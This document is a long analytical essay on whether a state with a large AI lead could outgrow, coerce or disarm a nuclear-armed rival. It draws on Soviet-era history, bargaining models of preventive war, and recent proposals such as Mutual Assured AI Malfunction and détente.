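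The controls mattered less than the Soviet Union's trouble in using the technology it obtained. Xerox sold it 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many of them idle and 85 per cent of design offices still copying drawings by hand. *Hard Then, Harder Now* concludes that this failure to absorb technology was perhaps the main reason for the gap. China does not have the same weakness, and its companies have improved on much of the foreign technology they acquired. Controls on China would therefore have to cause much of the lag that the Soviet system caused on its own.

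Export controls would have to work in worse conditions against China than they did against the Soviet Union. The Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* notes that CoCom, which coordinated the Western embargo, benefited from the small amount of trade between the blocs, whereas China is central to world trade. America's allies also have more to lose from a break with China than they had from the embargo on the Soviet Union, and many feel less threatened now. The United States began restricting sales to particular Chinese companies under the first Trump administration and extended the controls to the chip industry in 2022. By 2025 it was also negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands to limit the servicing of chipmaking machines in China.

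Export controls tend to expand as governments realise how many civilian goods have military uses. A 1976 American report recommended controlling manufacturing know-how as well as finished products, and restricting even ordinary commercial computers because they would make Soviet users more familiar with the technology. Each extension gives exporters in allied countries another reason to cheat. Thresholds also go out of date. CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* describes how buyers in the 1990s got round American limits on computer performance by linking many weaker chips together. It argues that controls can make a rival's projects more expensive and its products worse, but not enough to give the United States an advantage.

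That scepticism is convincing at ordinary growth rates. CoCom's members had to keep up their embargo for 45 years, which gave the Soviet Union plenty of time to find leaks. If a bloc grew by 30 per cent a year and its rival by 3 per cent, controls would have to hold for only three years for the rival's relative size to halve. If the bloc grew by 4 per cent instead, they would have to hold for 72 years.

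## What an AI leader could take from a rival whose arsenal still works

Suppose a country kept its lead in AI until its economy was ten times the size of a nuclear-armed rival's, and the rival could still retaliate against any attack. The leading country could outbid the rival for anything that others were free to sell or give, but it could not threaten the rival's territory without putting its own cities at risk.

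### What money can win

The Soviet Union lost its European allies to a rival whose economy was, by the CIA's estimates, less than twice as large, so a tenfold lead seems more than enough to draw away another power's allies. An AI leader could offer a wavering government loans, weapons and the best AI systems, and its rival could not credibly threaten nuclear war to keep that ally. But the rival could still send troops, as Moscow did in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. Some allies would also stay whatever the leader offered. North Korea has kept its alliance with China although South Korea is far richer, probably because North Korea's rulers doubt they would survive switching sides.

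How much a state can lose in this way depends on how many allies it has. China has one formal defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has promised to defend dozens of countries. The United States could therefore lose more if it fell behind.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that a United States that lost the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could still deter an invasion, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In their view, nuclear powers generally keep nuclear threats out of proxy wars, so the side with better conventional forces can expect to win. A country that led in AI might start more of these wars. The loser would give up the power to police the globe but keep its own territory, which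 was roughly Moscow's position by 1990.

The AI leader could still lose such wars. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that the United States had unquestionable technological dominance over Vietnam and the Taliban and lost to both.

An AI leader could take customers from a nuclear-armed rival more easily than it could win a war against it. If the leader sold better and cheaper goods, the rival could keep them out of its home market but could not stop other countries from buying them. The leader would also set many technical standards, the shared rules that let different companies' products work together, because these tend to follow the products most people use. Skilled people are harder to take, because a government can stop them from leaving. Nearly three million East Germans moved to the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Soviet nuclear weapons had not stopped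 them from leaving, but the wall largely did. Skilled people might be worth less, though, if AI systems did most of the research.

An economic lead might also help bring down the rival's government or split the state, though much less reliably. In January 1991 Western governments could restrain Gorbachev because he needed their money. An AI leader would have similar leverage over a rival whose banks and factories ran on the leader's systems. A rival that foresaw this could refuse the systems, but it would then fall behind faster.

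### Resources nobody owns yet

In his essay for Forethought, Davidson writes that a leading country could also dominate by taking resources nobody has claimed. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest such resource is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured the rest in space might raise its output a billionfold, if it did not run short of raw materials.

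A country that is ahead might not end up taking nearly everything. A country with 60 per cent of world output might claim only 60 per cent of the solar system, which would leave its share of the world economy unchanged. Other countries would also have good reason to resist a larger claim if they expected it to put them at the leader's mercy. Davidson thinks a winner-takes-all race is plausible but does not try to settle the question.

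The leader's share of space would depend largely on how quickly a country could use what it had claimed to claim more. Suppose two countries' holdings in space double every year, and one country starts three years before the other. When nothing is left to claim, the first country will have eight times as much as its rival, or 89 per cent of the total. If holdings double only every ten years, the same head start gives it about 55 per cent.

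The leader could make a temporary lead permanent even if it took only a share of the solar system proportional to its economic output. Davidson expects technology to reach its limits eventually, after which followers would catch up. But if the leader had 90 per cent of world output when countries divided up the solar system, and took 90 per cent of the solar system too, followers could copy all its technology and still never match its output.

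The rival's nuclear weapons would do little to stop the leader from claiming territory in space. The rival would never have owned that territory, and the consequences of the claim might not be clear for years, so few people would believe a threat to destroy cities over it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments from making such claims, but other states would have to be strong enough to enforce it.

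### The cap on coercion

An AI leader that wanted to seize its rival's own territory or change its rival's government would face a much harder problem. Winter-Levy argues that such contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves". The side that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of escalation tends to win. Even if neither side wants a nuclear war, the weaker state can take steps that make escalation or an accident more likely, leaving the stronger one to decide whether the dispute is worth the risk.

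A simple calculation shows why wealth counts for so little. If a country values getting its way at V and would lose D in a nuclear war, it should accept a risk of war up to

V ÷ (V + D)

Suppose each side would lose 100 in a nuclear war. A government defending its territory or its own survival might also value success at 100, and would then accept up to a 50 per cent risk of war. If the richer country values success at 10, it should back down once the risk passes about 9 per cent. These limits don't depend directly on either side's income. A country that grows much richer may have more to lose in a war, which would lower the risk it should accept.

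Winter-Levy's evidence is that the United States and South Korea can rarely make North Korea do anything it strongly opposes, even though their combined economic advantage over it is about a thousandfold. He adds that states have had very little success coercing nuclear-armed opponents with sanctions, cyberattacks or information campaigns.

But the cap depends on how willing the weaker state's leaders are to risk war, and in 1990 Gorbachev was not willing to risk one over Germany.

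A patient leader could also make many demands, each too small to fight over, which the blog post *superintelligence vs the second strike* calls salami-slicing. In its scenario, the leader uses conventional superiority, propaganda and deniable attacks on industry to win one concession at a time. The post cites the Soviet collapse as a case where economic pressure helped defeat a rival. But nobody can predict which demand will be one too many. A government may tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a minor provocation, so a cautious leader would have to stop well short of the limit.

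Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that the limit on what an AI leader could take also holds only while the rival can retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI destroyed that capacity, one state could gain an unrivalled ability to threaten and dominate the others.

### Whether a large enough lead would disarm the rival

Some writers expect that a large enough technological lead would let an AI leader neutralise a rival's nuclear arsenal. The Soviet collapse would then be the wrong model, because the leader would not have to settle for taking the rival's allies and markets. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", a claim that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes. According to *superintelligence vs the second strike*, a nuclear deterrent will mainly buy time, which is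 useless to a state that cannot develop or deploy AI of its own.

Lalwani writes that an attacker could remove a rival's second strike by finding and destroying the weapons, disabling the command system that orders their use, or building missile defences that stop whatever survives. Partial success in one makes the others easier. An attacker who delays the order to retaliate has more time to find the weapons, and one who destroys most of them leaves fewer for the defences to stop.

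Govind Pimpale, a policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that a large AI lead could make this combination work. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he writes that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering and the interceptor cost $100,000, the missile's owner would run out first. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but only for the country with the better AI. That country could then afford huge networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors.

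In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into this capability. The country might never have to use it if it built the systems openly, because the rival might give in without a war once it saw that it could not survive one.

Pimpale's figures only partly support a tenfold saving. In the accounts he examines from two rocket companies, research and administration take roughly half to 70 per cent of spending, and production takes the rest. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. A tenfold cut would also require production to be 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there, since a satellite component that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.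 But in his missile example, a tenfold saving would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile.

A very rich leader could afford a worse ratio. Winter-Levy said that the United States was discussing a system costing about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, which might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is about half a per cent of American output a year. If American output grew eightfold, the same system would cost less than a tenth of one per cent. So a large economic lead would make it easier to disarm a rival even if AI did not make interceptors cheaper.

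### Physics, countermeasures and certainty

More spending does not remove every obstacle. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined whether quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI could find missile submarines. He found that only AI that picks faint sounds out of ocean noise would improve detection, and only gradually. He thinks a threat to these submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He directly disagrees with Pimpale, who relies partly on satellites to find the submarines.

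Sanchez's study deserves more weight on submarines because he assessed the detection methods in detail, but he could only assess methods that people have already thought of. Winter-Levy accepts that AI might invent others. The Australian National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) dissented even before the recent advances in AI, warning that keeping missile submarines hidden might become impossible.

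Missile defence has to work almost perfectly. A system that stopped 95 per cent of the 80 warheads that Soviet planners counted on would let four through. For an even chance of stopping all 80, it would need a 99.1 per cent chance of stopping each one. The attacker can also add decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. A state whose missiles no longer got through could deliver warheads in other ways, such as with the nuclear-armed torpedo that Russia is developing.

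AI's effect on command systems is the hardest to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that AI could strengthen cyber defences as well as attacks. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground and would probably survive even a direct nuclear hit. Even cutting off a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order a launch if its leaders were dead.

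The rival would also respond, often cheaply. It could cover roads with netting, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Better technology can also help hide weapons. Stefanick (2025) observes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that improved underwater sensors and drones can protect submarines as well as hunt them. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, expects AI to be very good at faking satellite images and imitating a submarine's signature. He thinks any decisive lead in finding weapons may be brief, and hard to recognise at the time.

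The rival might not have enough time to do all of this. Winter-Levy says the danger depends on whether AI gives the leader new capabilities faster than other states can adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives an example of slow adaptation: the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Those 11 years are at least twice as long as Pimpale thinks a leader would need. The rival also might not know it had to hurry. It would probably notice thousands of new sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice that its enemy had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

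Netting and decoys would be ready much sooner than a new submarine, but some other quick fixes are dangerous. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or automate retaliation. Either would make the arsenal harder to disable and an accidental war more likely.

An attacker would also have to be very sure of success. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a condition for striking first. If we ignore the cost of the attack itself, the condition is the same as the formula given earlier, except that the risk is now the chance that the strike fails. If the prize is worth a hundredth of what retaliation would destroy, the attacker has to be 99 per cent sure that the strike will succeed.

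Lalwani imagines telling an American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. If the president thought there was a 10% chance the system was wrong, a disarming strike would fail this test by a wide margin. More data might not remove the doubt, because nobody can rehearse the strike against the real target.

Not everyone accepts so strict a standard. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from a nuclear war, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If retaliation would destroy only ten times what the attacker stands to gain, a 91 per cent chance of disarming the rival is enough to justify a strike. Even then, a government may decide not to strike. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union.

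These replies are convincing when the leader is a few years ahead, but most of them assume that the rival can afford to keep responding, so they are weaker when the leader has fifty times the rival's output and decades to use it.

### Being outcompeted and being disarmed

An outcompeted state may lose its allies, its rank and even its government while it can still devastate an attacker. If it were disarmed, it might keep all of these for a while, but only because its rival allowed it to. Goldstein and Salib think a country with the world's only usable arsenal could demand tribute or annex territory. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), "trampling" means using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival.

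The clearest test of the rival's deterrent is whether the leader still avoids actions that would provoke retaliation. If the leader arms the rival's neighbours but keeps its own troops out, as NATO has done in Ukraine, the deterrent is probably working. If it makes demands about the rival's borders or form of government and shows no worry about the response, that would suggest the deterrent is not working. The two governments might not be sure, since neither can find out without a war.

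A deterrent could also weaken even if the weapons stayed intact. One reader of *superintelligence vs the second strike* points out that AI systems can be spread widely and restored from backups after an attack. A leader whose industry ran on such systems, or had largely moved into space, would recover from retaliation more easily. In the formula, D would be smaller, so the leader would accept a higher risk of war. But the difference would be large only if the leader cared little about its citizens on Earth.

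The United States never came close to disarming the Soviet Union, even when it was good at tracking Soviet submarines, so the Soviet case is evidence only about what happens when a nuclear power is outcompeted. The United States also had less than twice the Soviet Union's output, so its inability to disarm the Soviets is weak evidence about what a country with ten or fifty times its rival's output could do.

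## Whether a nuclear-armed rival would accept being outgrown

Soviet leaders let their country lose its allies and its rank without going to war to stop it. German leaders in 1914, by contrast, accepted a serious risk of a European war, partly because the Russian army was growing and they feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Historians call a war preventive when a state attacks because it expects to be weaker later. The political scientist James Fearon notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 had started as a preventive war.

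Taylor looked only at wars, so his remark cannot show how often decline leads to one. Britain never fought the United States to keep its lead, and Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, argues that preventive motives rarely cause a war by themselves. Soviet restraint was therefore not an anomaly, but nobody in Washington could have counted on it in 1980.

### When a declining state has reason to fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they may fight anyway because nobody can make the settlement last. A rising state can promise not to press its advantage, but once it is stronger it will have good reason to ask for more. The declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime. In 1914 Russia could have promised restraint toward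 Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia grew stronger.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a condition for this. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one does better by fighting when

Δ × (1 − d) > d

Here Δ is how far its chance of winning a war will fall before the two sides can bargain again, and d is the share of the disputed value that a war would destroy.

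Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100 a year. The declining country has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 40 per cent chance from next year on, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent of the value. If it fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 90, or 54 a year. If it waits, its rival will be able to demand 54 and leave it 46, so it does better by fighting now. Its rival could offer it the whole 100 this year, 46 more than it could expect from fighting. But it would then get 8 a year less than if it had fought, and the extra 46 would be gone within six years. Both countries would do better than in a war if they permanently split the value, with 55 for the declining country and 45 for its rival. But from next year the rival could get 54 by threatening to fight, and nothing would hold it to 45.

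Nuclear weapons make d, the share of the stakes that a war would destroy, very large. Once a war would destroy half of what is at stake, no change in the odds can justify it, not even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat. A rapid decline makes peace harder to keep. If the declining country's chances of winning fell by one point a year for 20 years, its rival could keep the peace with a modest concession each year, but if they fell by 20 points at once, no concession would be large enough.

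The table shows how destructive a war could be and still make sense for the declining state, assuming that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output and that the whole decline comes at once.

| Decline | Chance of winning | War makes sense only if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union in the decade before 1985 (57% to 52% of American output) | 36% to 34% | 2% |
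| From equality to half the leader's output | 50% to 33% | 14% |
| From equality to a tenth of the leader's output | 50% to 9% | 29% |

On these assumptions, ten years of Soviet decline would not have justified even a small conventional war, while a fall to a tenth of the leader's output might justify quite a large one. None of the three would justify an all-out nuclear war. The outcomes of wars do not follow output this neatly, as the United States found in Vietnam.

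A declining state could still take a step that carried only a small risk of nuclear war. If an attack on its rival's laboratories had a 5 per cent chance of ending in total destruction and otherwise did the attacker no harm, d would be about 5 per cent. A fall in the odds of slightly more than five percentage points would then justify the attack.

A working arsenal also keeps Δ small, because even a much richer rival cannot safely demand territory from a state that can retaliate. That protection would disappear if the rival were about to gain the ability to disarm that state. Powell shows that states can usually bargain through gradual shifts in power but may fight over a sudden jump, and losing the ability to retaliate would be a very large jump.

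States may also fight because they cannot see what their rivals are building. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that preventive war over a military build-up requires uncertainty about it. On their account, if everyone can see the build-up long before it takes effect, the threat of attack deters it.

### The war scare of the early 1980s

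By the end of the 1970s the KGB had a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, the model combined some 40,000 weighted items covering the military, political and economic factors that Soviet specialists thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees supplied the data. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. The model's designers believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, though they preferred 70, and they considered 40 critical.

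If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the Politburo that they could not guarantee the country's security. A partly redacted passage mentions a claim that Moscow would then attack within a few weeks. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made any plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military operations.

The model was part of a wider programme called RYAN, from the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. From 1981, Soviet intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise strike. The fear had some basis, because Americans spying for Moscow had revealed how well the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines, and only 15 to 18 per cent of those carrying missiles were normally at sea.

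The tension peaked in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in the exercise Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war and that their warnings were propaganda. The advisory board later concluded that the fear had been real, and a study published by the CIA (1997) also found this view closer to the truth.

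Historians disagree about how close this came to war. Some, including John Lewis Gaddis and David Hoffman, treat the exercise as a near miss. Like Kramer and others, Miles (2020) rejects that account in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. Drawing on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, he finds that RYAN was still a fledgling research project in 1983 and for years afterwards, and that Warsaw Pact officials watched the exercise fairly calmly.

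Miles has the better evidence about that November, because the board relied heavily on Western intelligence and on reports from sources such as Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected. But Soviet leaders could worry about American superiority without expecting an attack that week. Miles quotes Andropov telling the East German security chief in July 1981 that the Americans were not willing to start a war. Andropov thought they wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war," which is very close to the fear Fearon describes.

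American analysts also simulated what the KGB model would have shown about a surprise attack. In the simulation, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their wartime objectives required. That was still about 1,500, nearly 20 times the 80 that Soviet planners counted on a few years later. Soviet leaders therefore had much less reason for alarm if they only wanted to deter a nuclear war than if they wanted to fight one successfully.

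By the KGB's own measure, the Soviet Union was close to the danger point, and its leaders responded with spying, alerts and civil-defence drills. An accidental war was probably the greater risk. In a surprise attack, Soviet leaders would have had at most ten minutes to decide whether to launch, and no more than three men could authorise it. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

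### Why the retreat of 1989–1991 stayed peaceful

Soviet leaders had time to adjust. The gap with the United States widened for more than a decade before the Soviet retreat, so gradually that there was no single year when they had to choose between fighting and giving in. Gorbachev could try milder remedies first. Even after he gave way over Germany, Soviet troops had until 1994 to leave the country.

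The terms were also fairly generous. In 1990 West Germany agreed to pay 12 billion marks towards withdrawing and rehousing the Soviet troops, and lent another 3 billion without interest. The unification treaty limited the German armed forces to 370,000 people, ruled out German nuclear weapons and kept foreign troops out of the former East Germany. Another treaty, in November 1990, required Moscow to give up far more equipment than NATO, but it formally treated NATO and the Warsaw Pact as equals by setting the same limits for both on tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe. Bush also avoided publicly celebrating the fall of the Berlin Wall, partly to spare Gorbachev trouble with Soviet hardliners.

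War would not have solved the Soviet Union's problems, because it could not have made Soviet factories more productive or Western banks more willing to lend. Moscow could have destroyed American industry only by losing its own cities. Its nuclear arsenal made conquest very unlikely, so peace on the available terms looked humiliating but survivable.

The Soviet state did not survive the loss of Eastern Europe. Hardly anyone in Moscow had expected that in 1989, and the leaders who accepted the loss did not know it would end the Union. When some of them saw the end coming in August 1991, they tried to seize power. A future leader in the same position would know what happened to the Soviet Union and might resist much earlier.

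He would also know that, during the bargaining over German reunification in February 1990, Baker suggested to Gorbachev that NATO's jurisdiction would not move east. The final treaty's limits on NATO covered only East German territory, and the alliance later took in all of Moscow's former allies in the region. Politicians and historians still argue about whether this broke a promise. Either way, the expansion is what Fearon's theory would predict of a side that had become much stronger.

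### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

The best-known argument that a rival would not accept falling far behind in AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and a technology entrepreneur. They write that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities." They expect a state to disable a rival's AI project if it sees the rival getting close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If every government knows this, none should try for a monopoly. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and believe it already exists.

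The attacker would start with espionage. It could then secretly corrupt training data or damage chips, openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles at the building. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They doubt that putting data centres underground would protect a government, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of attack means, and using AI inspectors that report whether a site is following the rules but don't reveal its secrets.

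Powell's condition shows why sabotage is tempting. Sabotage could prevent a large shift in power with much smaller expected losses than war, provided the victim does not escalate. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, also applies the argument to the United States, which might reasonably threaten cyberattacks on China's data centres if China were about to reach superintelligence.

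There are several objections:

- Sabotage may stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.
- Each side has to know what the other is doing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes stability depend on both having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. Satellites can see large data centres, but they cannot see a better training method.
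- The threat may not be believable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that a state would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, or that it could destroy the whole programme. It adds that a state might still take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself at explosive speed.

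The proposal also does not deal well with a rival that is outgrown. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to attack only destabilising projects and leave everyday AI services alone. Yet they also expect advanced chips to become the basis of economic power. A country could therefore avoid destabilising projects, never try for a monopoly, and still come to produce ten times as much as its rival. To stop that, the rival would have to attack the leader's ordinary economy year after year, which would look much more like war than occasional sabotage would.

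Goldstein and Salib give a reason to think that a nuclear-armed rival might tolerate being outgrown. Its own territory would be safe as long as its deterrent worked, and they do not expect all-out nuclear war to become much more likely. If AI threatened the deterrent, the weaker state would take desperate precautions. Besides automating retaliation, it might hide a stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there, where missile defence would be useless. It would hope that the prospect of damage to the climate would deter everyone.

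A government might not know which situation it was in. In 1983 Soviet leaders had an arsenal that could have devastated the United States, yet their intelligence services still looked for signs of a first strike. A state falling behind in AI would have to assess its rival's secret research, which is harder than counting missiles.

### The call for détente

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, fears that China will act on this kind of suspicion. American companies had AI systems that could find serious flaws in widely used software, and Chinese companies had no equivalent yet. Anthropic, one of the American companies, said publicly that the United States should lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and estimated that it could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping could reasonably conclude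 that waiting is dangerous.

Ferguson expects any early move to be against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the most advanced chips. China could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports, rather than invade or blockade the island, and leave Washington to decide whether to fight over the claim. Such a move fits Powell's model well, because a fairly limited action now could prevent a large loss of power later.

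He therefore calls for détente, a deliberate easing of tension, based on an AI arms control agreement. The Soviet Union would not discuss limits on strategic weapons until it had caught up, but he argues that China needs talks now because it is behind and feels vulnerable. He thinks talks would suit the United States too, because it has spent more on debt interest than on defence since 2024 and can't easily afford another arms race.

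Ferguson has little direct evidence of what Xi thinks. He cites an article in which China's security chief, Chen Yixin, called for more work on the risks of frontier technologies, but a minister could write that without planning to act against Taiwan.

In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026), Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and film director, considers such agreements unwise and unlikely to work, because governments can hide or falsify software and training data, and inspectors would have excellent opportunities to spy. He discloses investments in many AI companies, which give him an interest in avoiding limits. His point about verification is still a good one, though it applies less to large data centres and advanced chips, which are harder to hide. He also accepts that the two governments could cooperate to stop AI from starting a war by accident or helping terrorists.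 Such cooperation would at least make mistakes like those feared in 1983 less likely.

### What Chinese leaders learned from the Soviet collapse

China's leaders have studied the Soviet collapse closely. In response to it, Deng Xiaoping advised the party to keep a low profile abroad and pressed for faster market reforms on a tour of southern China in 1992. He thought communist rule would not last unless it raised living standards. Party researchers later produced long lists of Soviet mistakes, including economic stagnation and the arms race with the United States.

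Xi has emphasized loyalty more. In a December 2012 speech in Guangdong that soon leaked, he said the Soviet party fell because its members' convictions had wavered. He also blamed the separation of the army from the party, and complained that nobody had been man enough to resist at the end. A month later he told senior officials that attacks on Lenin, Stalin and the Soviet past had confused people and helped destroy the party.

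In the same January speech, Xi told party members to recognise the West's long-term advantages in economics, technology and military power, and to prepare for a long period of both cooperation and struggle. He still expected socialism to win eventually. These speeches are weak evidence about foreign policy, since Xi was demanding discipline from party members. But they fit China's behaviour over decades, when it accepted second place while it caught up.

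A state that expects to be stronger later has no reason to start a preventive war. Chinese leaders could be patient because they expected their position to strengthen over time, as Soviet leaders had until about the 1970s. A lasting American lead in AI could end that belief. Their response would then depend heavily on whether they thought they were losing only rank, which Deng's advice would help them bear, or also the party's hold on power.

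Xi's account of 1991 suggests that he would use force at home much sooner than Gorbachev did. It is weaker evidence about war abroad, except perhaps over Taiwan. Gorbachev let Poland leave the Soviet bloc but blockaded Lithuania because he saw Lithuania as part of his own state, which is how the Chinese government sees Taiwan.

### Whether sharing the gains would help

A leading country could afford to pay its rival to keep the peace. If its economy were ten times the size of its rival's, giving away 1 per cent of its output would raise the rival's income by 10 per cent. In the earlier example, the rising country could have kept the peace by giving up 8 of its 54 each year. But it is hard to convince the rival that the payments will continue.

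Liam Patell and Oliver Guest examine this problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Spending heavily on reassurance in advance proves very little, because an aggressive government would pay just as much to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise is not much better, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Even if the rival trusted the current government, it could not know who would be in charge later or how power would change them.

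Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where the leader hands over assets that it gets back only if it keeps its word, though there may be no deposit large enough to match what it could gain by cheating. Building AI systems that are incapable of helping to attack other countries would be more reassuring, but nobody knows how to do this reliably or how to prove to a suspicious rival that it has been done. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible at all, because the leader then only has to make attacking look less worthwhile to the rival than waiting.

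Fearon mentions an older solution, in which the rising state gives away some of the source of its new strength. In the balance-of-power diplomacy of earlier centuries, a state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too. With AI, the leader could let its rival have advanced chips, the designs for making them, or copies of the best models. These are much harder to take back than money. But sharing them would narrow the lead, and Davidson argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only by stopping its technology from spreading. A leader that shared enough for its rival to believe it would probably have to give up on outgrowing everyone else.

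Sharing wealth would help most if the rival mainly feared being poor or dependent, but would do little if it feared losing its deterrent, because extra income doesn't protect against a disarming strike. The German settlement of 1990 combined money with limits on troops and weapons, and an AI settlement would probably need both. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences to protect each other's ability to retaliate. An AI leader with no plans to attack would give up fairly little by accepting a similar limit on interceptors and submarine-tracking networks, and other countries could detect large violations themselves.
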